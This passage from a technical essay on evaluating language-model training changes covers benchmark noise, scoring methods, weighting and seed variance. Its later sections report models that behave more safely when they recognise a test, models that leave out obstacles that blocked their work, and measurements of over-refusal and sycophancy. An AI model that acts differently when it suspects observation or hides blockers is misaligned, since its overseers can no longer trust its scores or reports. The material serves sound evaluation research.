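A smoother curve is weak evidence of a better measurement. Merged models at neighbouring points share most of their checkpoints, so their scores will be similar whatever the benchmark measures. Wang and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which they pretrained 12 small models with different settings and then gave them all the same supervised finetuning. When they ranked the pretrained models by one answer per problem, finetuning reversed the order of half of the 66 pairs, so the ranking was no better than chance for choosing which model to finetune. Finetuning reversed only 15 pairs when they ranked the models by pass@16 instead.

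Pass@16 takes roughly 16 times as much computation as a single answer, and it measures success in any of 16 attempts, which may not be what the team cares about. It also works badly on multiple-choice tests. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random each time has a 68% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right. On MMLU, moving from a single answer to pass@4 lowered τ from 0.89 to 0.71. Pass@16 would also be a bad measure of honesty, because a model could bluff in 15 of 16 attempts and still pass.

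### Scoring the probability of the right answer

A right-or-wrong score ignores how close a model came to the right answer. Suppose the right answer is "Paris", and a training change raises the probability the model gives it from 10% to 40%, but the model gives one wrong answer a probability of 50% both before and after the change. If the model always picks its most probable answer, it scores zero both times.

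Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, so lower is better. If training raises the probability of the five-byte answer "Paris" from 10% to 40%, bits per byte falls from 3.32/5, or 0.66, to 1.32/5, or 0.26. The calculation doesn't sample answers, so it takes little compute and has no noise from sampling.

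Heineman and colleagues compared bits per byte with ordinary scores on 30 benchmarks. They also fitted scaling laws, which are curves that predict a large model's result from those of smaller ones, and measured how far the predictions missed. Each cell gives the ordinary score's figure first, then the figure for bits per byte:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Scaling-law error |
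|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51% → 90% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89% → 92% | 4.3% → 0.4% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73% → 73% | 0.5% → 1.3% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82% → 83% | 3.5% → 18.6% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% | 7.6% → 27.8% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, and scaling-law error fell on 73%. The largest gains came on programming and mathematics, where small models rarely produce a correct answer. But scaling-law predictions became much worse on SQuAD and Jeopardy, possibly because the error is measured relative to the true value. If a large model's true result is 0.10 bits per byte, a prediction of 0.128 has an error of 28%, even though it is off by only 0.028 bits per byte.

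The formula for decision accuracy uses the same measure for small and large models, so the 95% on MBPP describes how well small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte. A team that cares about working programs still needs evidence that bits per byte tracks the pass rate.

That link is weaker after post-training. A pretrained model continues text, and a short reference answer is a natural continuation of a question. A tuned model might correctly answer "The capital of France is Paris" and so assign a low probability to a reply that starts with "Paris". Honesty tests are harder still, since "I don't know", "I'm not sure" and "I can't find a reliable figure" may all be acceptable. Tuning can move probability from one of these to another, which changes bits per byte without changing the behaviour.

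*RLPR* (2025), which used the probability of a reference answer as a training reward, ran into this problem. It found that multiplying token probabilities, the usual way to combine them, made the reward too sensitive to small differences such as synonyms. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, their geometric mean is 0.20, while their ordinary mean is 0.60. *RLPR* switched to the ordinary mean, which tracked the quality of answers better.

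Accuracy and probability can also give different results when the wording is fixed. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better perplexity, a measure closely related to bits per byte, only if its accuracy rises enough to match. For example, one model might answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always give its chosen answer a probability of 80%, while another answers 85% correctly but always gives its choice 99%. The first averages 0.72 bits per question and the second 1.01, so the more accurate model looks worse. Training can also improve probability without a matching gain in accuracy. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), models rewarded for the log-probability of the reference answer solved about as many problems as models rewarded for right answers,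 or more, and had much better perplexity.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested proxy measures on 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks. The models' average loss on web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with their benchmark scores. A weighted loss on a stronger model's written reasoning did no better, at 0.33. A combination of 80 statistics about each token, such as how highly the model ranked the stronger model's next word, reached 0.81 on benchmarks not used to fit it. The models came from six families, so tuning is not the only reason the simple measures failed. For a tuned model, ordinary scoring with several answers per item is usually safer.

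### How the Olmo 3 team built its suite

Ettinger and colleagues combined several of these methods in the suite for Olmo 3's base models. The suite has 43 tests, more than four times as many as they used for the previous generation. They expect a new dataset to affect a skill such as programming, not just one test of it, so they average scores within groups of tests that should respond alike. To find the groups, they collected 23,000 scores from 70 open models and clustered benchmarks that ranked the models similarly. They then moved a few tests by hand so that each group had one format. The six groups cover science multiple choice, other multiple choice, short written answers, mathematics, programming, and filling gaps in code.

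Experiments with models of up to about 1 billion weights use an easy version of the suite, scored in bits per byte. Larger runs use ordinary scores.

They then measured each test's signal-to-noise ratio, using the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-weight model and ten other developers' models trained with similar computing power. As a result, they replaced random 1,000-item subsets with full test sets where they could, which lowers the standard error from 1.6 points to 0.5 for a 10,000-item test with a score near 50%. They also sampled more answers to each programming problem.

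Some tests remained too noisy for the averages. BoolQ was removed altogether, but CRUXEval was kept as a separate score because no other test in the suite measures whether a model can work out a program's input or output. A filter based on noise alone would have treated the two the same way.

### Weighting benchmarks by their noise

A team can give a noisy benchmark less weight instead of removing it. Precision weighting gives each benchmark a weight of 1/*s*², where *s* is the standard error of its change. In the ten-benchmark example, honesty rose by 6 points and instruction following fell by 4. The difference between two runs had a standard deviation of 7.1 points on one programming test and 0.71 on each of the other nine benchmarks, so the programming test gets a hundredth of the weight of any other. The weighted average rises by 0.22 points with a standard error of 0.24. That is a rise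 of 0.9 standard errors, compared with 0.3 for the plain average.

Weighting each benchmark by the inverse of its squared standard error gives the least noisy estimate if every benchmark measures the same effect. If the effects differ, these weights can favour the wrong benchmarks. On a 1,000-item benchmark, a score of 98% has a standard error of 0.44 points, compared with 1.58 points for a score of 50%. The nearly saturated benchmark would therefore get almost 13 times the weight of the one with plenty of room to improve.

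Wang recommends combining *z*-scores (changes divided by their standard errors) instead, so that a swing of 7.1 points on the programming test counts the same as a swing of 0.71 on honesty. The combined score is

combined *z* = (*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*z*<sub>k</sub>) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>²)

The weights *w* express how much each benchmark matters. Wang suggests starting with every weight at 1, so that all benchmarks count equally. Setting each weight to the square root of the benchmark's number of questions makes every question count equally instead, but this makes less sense when the benchmarks test different abilities.

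The example has expected *z*-scores of +8.5 for honesty, −5.7 for instruction following and zero for the other eight benchmarks. With equal weights, the combined score is (8.5 − 5.7)/√10, or 0.9. The noisy test no longer dominates, but the loss still offsets most of the gain, and including the eight zeros makes the combined score smaller. The formula also assumes that errors are independent across benchmarks. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.3, the correct score would be about 0.5.

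The choice of weights can change whether the combined score shows improvement or harm. If the team gives honesty a weight of 3 and everything else 1, the combined score is +4.7, strong evidence of improvement. If it gives instruction following the weight of 3 instead, the score is −2.0, significant evidence of harm. So the team has to choose the weights before it sees the results and publish the separate *z*-scores alongside the total. Wang advises looking at the separate scores first to see whether they agree.

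To detect any change, good or bad, with one number, a team can add up the squares of the *z*-scores, so that gains and losses don't cancel. In the example, the sum is 104. For ten independent benchmarks with no real change, the sum averages 10 and exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time.

Rescaling scores also leaves open which benchmarks to include in the summary. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compares nine preference-tuning settings by their average standardized score. To test how much the winner depended on the choice of benchmarks, the researchers repeatedly drew a new set from the original ones, allowing repeats. The original winner came first again in only 48% to 71% of the draws, depending on model size.

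### One main outcome and a limit on each loss

The small team's procedure, with honesty as the main outcome and a 2-point limit on the loss in every other test, needs no weights. In the example, it gives a clearer answer than any of the averages:

| Summary | Expected result | What the team would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.20 points, 0.3 standard errors | Almost nothing |
| Precision-weighted average | +0.22 points, 0.9 standard errors | Very little |
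| Combined *z*-score, equal weights | 0.9 | Very little |
| Sum of squared *z*-scores | 104, against a threshold of 18.3 | Something changed |
| Main outcome with limits | Honesty +6.0, instruction following −4.0 | The data works but does too much harm |

Each limit on loss adds a test that could reject a good change. If the team requires a non-inferiority test at the 5% level on the eight quiet benchmarks other than honesty, a change that does no harm will pass all eight only about 37% of the time with one run of each recipe, but more than 99% of the time with three. On the noisy programming benchmark, the same change would need about 107 runs of each recipe for a 90% chance of passing, so the team has to accept a wider limit there or leave that benchmark out of the rule and report it separately.

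Small losses can also add up over many decisions. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies systems that keep revising their own prompts. It accepts a revision only if the average score rises by a set margin and no task category falls too far below a reference level. If the reference is the current version and the limit is 2 points, ten accepted revisions can lower one category by 20 points. Using the starting version as the reference limits the total loss to 2 points plus measurement error. A stricter option is to use each category's best level so far as its reference.

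In experiments with language models that edited prompts for reasoning tasks, 13 of 30 runs without a reference level lost a category at some point while the average rose. The loss was never visible in the final version. None of the 30 runs with a reference level that could not move down lost a category.

This approach accepts fewer changes and needs much more test data. Hamm and Zhang's guarantee allows for measurement error twice, and their formula gives an error of 5.8 points for ten categories, two versions, 1,000 items per category and a 5% risk of being wrong. A limit of 2 points therefore guarantees only that no category loses more than 13.6 points (2 + 2 × 5.8). The formula is cautious because it holds for any pattern of scores, but lowering the error to 1 point would take about 33,000 items per category. A team that retrains its model also has to allow for run-to-run variance, which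 doesn't arise when only the prompt changes.

The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that damage to abilities the team doesn't test may go unnoticed under any such limit.

### What a quiet suite can leave out

Choosing benchmarks for low noise can remove tests a team needs. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a Hindi model, started with ten benchmarks and kept the six whose scores rose steadily during pretraining. It dropped the rest, including TruthfulQA, because their scores were noisy or didn't follow training progress. That choice makes sense for tracking a pretraining run, but TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and there is little reason to expect training on more web text to steadily improve that. A team that reused the six benchmarks for preference tuning would have no test of truthfulness.

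Selecting tests based on past models' scores can also make a suite less useful for new models. If every existing model fails a test, their scores hardly differ, so the signal is close to zero and the team may drop the test just before a new method makes progress on it. Grouping tests by old rankings has a similar weakness, because two tests that ranked 70 earlier models alike may have scores that move in opposite directions when a model is trained on data about bluffing.

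One reply is that noise should never be the only criterion. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out the best weights for a benchmark whose designer knows that developers will train for it. In the simplest case,

weight = importance × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

Improvability measures how easily developers can raise the score, noise is a variance, and risk aversion is how much developers dislike uncertain results. If improvability and risk aversion are both 1, a test with an importance of 3 and a noise of 1 gets a weight of 1.5, while a test with an importance of 1 and a noise of 0.1 gets 0.91. The more important test gets the larger weight although it is ten times as noisy. The formula is meant to steer developers' effort, so a team can't use it directly to judge a training change, but the reasoning supports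 keeping a noisy honesty test.

Another reply is to hold some benchmarks back. Ettinger and colleagues set aside four and did not run Olmo 3 on them until after its release, so those tests could not influence any decision. Two of them test mathematics and programming, which allows a comparison with the development suite. The table gives Olmo 3's lead over Marin, an open model from Stanford of about the same size:

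| | Lead on the development average | Lead on the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 32 billion weights | 12.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 15.1 | 3.5 |
| Programming, 32 billion | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Programming, 7 billion | 9.3 | 11.3 |

The lead in mathematics is much smaller on the held-out test than on the development suite. Much of the difference arises because scores on the held-out test are closer together in general. The twelve models in the larger comparison span 21 points on it and 58 on the development average. The team may also have fitted its data to the development suite, but with only one held-out test per skill, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining difference comes from such overfitting.

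## Why alignment tuning is especially hard to judge

Suppose the team repairs the loss in instruction following and announces that its new data makes the model more honest without harming its abilities. Developers often describe behaviour tuning this way. The claim that the model became more honest needs different evidence from the claim that its abilities did not suffer.

### A gain and an absence of loss

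The first claim is about a narrow gain. One run of each recipe can support that claim if the effect is as large as the 6-point rise in honesty and the team already knows how noisy the honesty test is.

The second claim covers every other ability that users rely on, and the team needs non-inferiority tests to support it. Suppose the new data does no harm on a benchmark with a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.5 points. Two runs of each recipe are enough for a 90% chance of ruling out a loss of 2 points, but ruling out a loss of 0.5 points takes 18 of each.

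An average over capability benchmarks supports neither claim. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used each of six algorithms to train a chat model with 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics problems. Scores on GSM8K, a test of similar problems, ranged from 38.7% to 58.0%. The average of three general tests (ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) ranged only from 59.0% to 59.5%, and the model scored 59.3% before this training. Someone who saw only that average could not tell the best algorithm from the worst, or either from the model before this training.

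Li concludes that no method harmed general abilities, but the average is weak evidence for that too. In a model with 7 billion weights, an algorithm called SimPO lowered the average by 0.56 points, with drops of 0.77 on ARC Challenge and 0.95 on WinoGrande, which have about 1,200 questions each. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the standard error of the change in the average is about 0.66 points, so a true loss of almost 2 points is possible. The rule may overstate the noise if the training changed few answers, but then the drop of 0.56 would be harder to attribute to noise. None of the three tests, as usually scored, would show that a model had started to refuse ordinary questions.

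### Small tests of behaviour

Most tests of behaviour are far smaller than a knowledge test such as MMLU. These are some common ones, with the standard error of one score when the model answers each item once:

| Behaviour | Test | Items | Standard error at 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | JailbreakBench | 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | XSTest, safe prompts | 250 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
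| Following instructions | IFBench | 300 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 541 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Chat quality, as a win rate against another model | AlpacaEval | 805 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Not repeating common falsehoods | TruthfulQA | 817 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

If a team halves its model's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 5%, only about 12 XSTest prompts change.

Some tests score only part of their questions, so their results are noisier than the total number of questions suggests. One way to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is to object to a model's answers and count how often it gives up a correct one. Only the questions that the model first answers correctly count. If it gets 60 of 100 right and gives up 20% of those answers, the standard error of that 20% is 5.2 points, because it is based on 60 questions.

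A training change can also alter which questions count toward the score. Suppose the old model gets 60 questions right and gives up 6 of those answers, or 10%, after an objection. The new model does the same on those 60, but it also gets 20 harder questions right and gives up 8 of them. Its rate is 14 out of 80, or 17.5%, so it looks more sycophantic, even though it still has 66 correct answers after the objections, compared with the old model's 54. The team can avoid this by comparing the two versions only on questions that both answer correctly at first. Honesty tests that count bluffs on questions the model can't answer have the same problem, because training can change which questions those are.

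### Noise and bias from a model judge

A program can check whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs, but telling a refusal from an honest admission of ignorance usually takes a judge, often another language model.

Judges add some noise. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models answered the same prompts with five different sampling seeds. Even at temperature 0, the verdict on whether the model had refused changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. For Qwen 2.5, at least 9 of the 81 changes came from the judge alone. At temperature 1, verdicts changed for 12% to 24% of prompts. More items and more answers per item reduce this noise.

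They don't reduce a judge's bias. Suppose a share *r* of answers are honest admissions of ignorance. The judge misses a share *b* of these and wrongly credits a share *a* of the other answers. Then

measured score = *r*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *r*)*a*

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both versions of the model, the measured change is the true change multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* = 5% and *b* = 10%, a true rise of 6 points appears as 5.1.

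The larger danger is that tuning changes the style of the answers, which changes the judge's error rate. Suppose the model admits ignorance on 30% of the questions it can't answer, both before and after training, and bluffs on the rest. After training, its bluffs sound more tentative, such as "I could be wrong, but it was 1912". If the judge counted 5% of bluffs as admissions before training and counts 15% afterward, the honesty score rises by 7 points (10% of the remaining 70%) with no new admissions. The same rise would appear with every training seed. To detect the change in the judge's errors, the team could have people label a sample of answers from both versions, without telling them which is which, and calculate the judge's error rates for each.

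Win rates have a similar weakness. Judges that compare chat answers tend to favour longer ones, so AlpacaEval includes a length-adjusted win rate.

### Repeated safety tuning

Behaviour scores also vary between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results for models finetuned on ordinary instruction data with five seeds each. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. But finetuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case, so a single run would have shown the direction of the effect, though not its size.

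*Safety for Whom?* (2026) studies tuning meant to change what a model refuses. The researchers trained the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model using three recipes and two seeds, and scored the models after each pass through the data. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests, 4.1 for refusals of political requests and 8.0 for wrongly refusing XSTest's harmless prompts. These are the worst cases over up to 12 passes, so the typical gap is smaller, but an 8-point gap on XSTest is 20 prompts, enough to be mistaken for a useful improvement. The effects of the paper's main data change were much larger than any of these gaps.

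Longer training could also make a model refuse fewer harmless requests and comply with more harmful ones. The average of its helpfulness and safety scores could then stay flat even though both had changed.

The spread was smaller in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of whether models stay safe as they learn a series of tasks. The standard deviation over three seeds was between 0.5 and 2.5 points for the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that succeeded. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, it takes six runs of each recipe to detect a 5-point change 90% of the time.

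Models can differ even when the overall rate is stable. The title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that two runs of one recipe can be vulnerable to different attacks. The paper also notes that earlier collections of models trained with many seeds included none trained to refuse.

### Scoring reasoning models ten times

Some of the best evidence on how repetition changes conclusions about post-training comes from mathematics, where scoring is easier. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, rescored published reasoning models on six mathematics benchmarks with the same software and hardware. On the smallest benchmarks, they used ten sampling seeds. The table shows the mean and the standard deviation across seeds for DeepSeek's R1-Distill model with 1.5 billion weights and four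 models that other developers made from it by reinforcement learning:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, the starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the rescoring, Open-RS2's lead on AIME 2024 was 2.6 points with a standard error of 2.9, so it could easily be noise. DeepScaleR's lead was 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, and it gained a similar amount on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in most of the models trained this way from R1-Distill, with DeepScaleR the clear exception.

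The same study found that some post-training did help. Supervised finetuning on written reasoning took a Qwen model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains when it started from base models.

Ten repetitions on one machine can still give a misleading score. When the researchers ran the same models on five computer clusters, one model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between clusters, even after they averaged over seeds.

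The seeds in this study controlled only the sampling of answers, and each published model came from a single training run, so the results apply only to those models and can't be generalized to their training recipes. Later studies, including those of the Greek finetune and random rewards, also repeated the training.

### A seed that had no effect

Li's comparison of algorithms also repeated the training with several seeds, but at first every repetition was the same run. The component that shuffles the training data uses seed 0 unless the program gives it another, and Li's program didn't. As a result, nearly all the supervised and preference-tuned models got exactly the same score each time. A 1.5-billion-weight model trained with DPO, for example, scored 51.18% on GSM8K for all three seeds.

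After fixing the bug, Li retrained five algorithms at this size with three seeds each. All except supervised finetuning are forms of preference tuning.

| Algorithm | Before the fix, every seed | After the fix, three seeds | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 | 2.17 |
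| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 | 2.18 |

(The paper prints smaller standard deviations, such as 1.78 for SimPO, because it divides by the number of runs instead of one less, which underestimates the spread when there are only three.)

The order of the means didn't change, but the scores were less precise than they had appeared. SimPO's original score was 2.4 to 6.6 points higher than its three later scores. KTO's mean is lower than IPO's, but KTO scores higher in three of the nine possible pairings of a KTO run with an IPO run.

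Li's best-known result is that the ranking changes with model size. In the model with 7 billion weights, SimPO rose from last place to first, with a score of 85.8%, and supervised finetuning fell from first to last, with 76.4%. Li didn't repeat these runs after the fix, so each score is in effect from one run. If the standard deviation is about 2.2 points, as it was for the two noisiest algorithms at the smaller size, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3.1 points. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over supervised finetuning is probably real, but its 2-point lead over DPO could easily be luck.

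Much of that lead also depends on how the scoring program finds the answer. With a more flexible rule for extracting it, the same models have these scores:

| 7 billion weights | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Supervised finetuning | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Under the flexible rule, SimPO drops to fourth, only 0.7 points ahead of supervised finetuning. It was 12.5 points behind at the smaller size, so it does catch up as the models grow. But it goes from worst to best only under the strict rule.

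Li also trained 20 variants of DPO five times each and found none significantly better than the original, using a *p*-value threshold of 0.0026 (5% divided by the 19 comparisons). DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If a variant's scores varied as much, five runs of each method would detect a difference 80% of the time only if it was about 5.5 points or more. Li puts this minimum at 1 point. One variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, so the experiment can't rule out useful improvements. Twelve of the variants also ended with identical training losses for all five seeds, a sign of the same bug, and the paper doesn't explain why their scores still differed.

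A team can check for this problem by comparing the training losses of two runs with different seeds. If the losses match to the last decimal place, the seed is probably not reaching the part of the program that should use it.

### Seed sensitivity along different tuning paths

How many runs a team needs may depend on the tuning method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, finetuned three base models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They made eleven versions of the training data, with between 0% and 100% of the examples giving the Democratic answer. They then measured the share of Democratic answers among the model's answers that matched either party's majority.

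They repeated five tuning paths with three seeds, which changed the order of the data, the starting values of the LoRA matrices and, in reinforcement learning, the sampled answers. They then calculated the standard deviation across seeds at each of the eleven mixtures. The table gives the root mean square of these standard deviations in percentage points. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to the same question.

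| Tuning path | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning only | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Adding DPO to supervised finetuning reduced the variation in all three models. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO can be less stable because the answers it learns from also depend on the seed. But the ranking of the paths differed between models, and GRPO followed by DPO was the steadiest path for Qwen3 and the least steady for the other two.

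These differences affect how many runs a team needs. On OLMo 2, detecting a 5-point change in this score 90% of the time would take 2 runs of each recipe with DPO and 35 with GRPO.

The main effect in the study was larger than the noise. When 60% of the training examples gave the Democratic answer, the finetuned Llama model sided with the Democrats 72% of the time. When 40% did, it sided with them 26% of the time. The same exaggeration appeared with all three seeds. Scores on eight general benchmarks did not change systematically with the political mixture, so their average would not have shown which party's answers a model favoured.

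When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the relationship between the training mixture and the measured preference usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned to favour certain option numbers along with certain opinions. Repeating the training with different seeds did not reveal this problem, because every seed trained on the same numbering and so could reproduce the original result.

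### When a model recognises a test

The last of the five premises was that scores must track the behaviour developers want. Evaluation awareness can undermine this premise, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than with real users.

*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, looked at whether open models, including Olmo 3, mention in their reasoning that they might be being tested. A judge model flagged between 3% and 6% of answers as doing so. The models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers than in the others. Olmo 3.1, which differs from Olmo 3 only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, mentioned a possible test about twice as often.

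The amount this adds to a safety score is the share of answers that mention a test multiplied by the extra refusal rate, which is at most 6% of 18 points, or 1.1 points. With an extra refusal rate of 18 points, a training change that doubles the mentions from 3% to 6% would raise the score by 0.5 points without making the model any safer in real use. That is small compared with the noise on a 100-item test, but repeating the test would not remove it. If mentions rose from 3% to 50%, the false improvement would be 8.5 points.

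Alignment tuning can change how often a model mentions tests. Bharadwaj tracked this through Olmo 3's training, using eight answers to each of 444 harmful prompts. Mentions were rare in pretraining, rose during supervised finetuning, fell sharply after DPO and rose again during reinforcement learning. The training data may explain this. On the same set of safety prompts, 21% of the example answers for supervised finetuning mentioned a test, compared with 8% of the preferred answers for DPO. If the team in the example gets its new preference pairs from a different model, it could unintentionally change how often its own model mentions tests, and so change its safety scores.

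It is less clear that mentioning a test causes refusals, since blatantly harmful prompts may produce both. When Bharadwaj compared answers to the same prompt, those that mentioned a test were still more likely to be refusals, but the difference was modest and varied a lot between checkpoints. In an experiment cited by Jonnalagadda (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added sentences about testing to models' reasoning or removed them, and found little effect on behaviour.

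That result doesn't show that awareness is harmless, because the written sentence may be only a sign of it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, a kind of label in program code, more often when a task looked like a test. After they suppressed every detected mention of testing, one model still used the hints 7 points more often in test-like tasks, and a smaller model used them 65 points more often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which damping internal features associated with fake or suspicious content reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour. Researchers had picked these features from those that became stronger during alignment training, so the tuning that improved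 the model's scores may also have made it better at noticing tests.

A team can't subtract a fixed amount from its score, because the bias can go either way. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when they think nothing real is at stake. The team can at least report how often each version mentions being tested, and compare the two versions on more realistic prompts. In Bharadwaj's tests, the most realistic benchmark produced the fewest mentions. If a safety gain shrinks as the prompts become more realistic, the gain may be partly a response to being tested.

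### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work.

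The better workplace behaviour could have cancelled out these omissions in an average. A customer who read that alignment was unchanged would then have no reason to check whether the model had finished the work it described.

OpenAI reports such tests one by one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate entries for respecting warnings, deception about code and honesty about a broken search tool. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on unreported obstacles, headed "Blocker Deception".

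When a developer runs many tests and looks at each result separately, a few will get worse by chance, although two related tests moving in the same direction are better evidence than one. And because the comparison is between two product versions, it can't show which training change caused the omissions.

The tests with similar scores are also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and takes similar scores as a sign of regression. If awareness makes the model behave better in tests, it could score the same as its predecessor while behaving worse in use, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether that happened.

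Because OpenAI knew about the omissions, it could add instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce them. It could not have chosen that fix from an average score.
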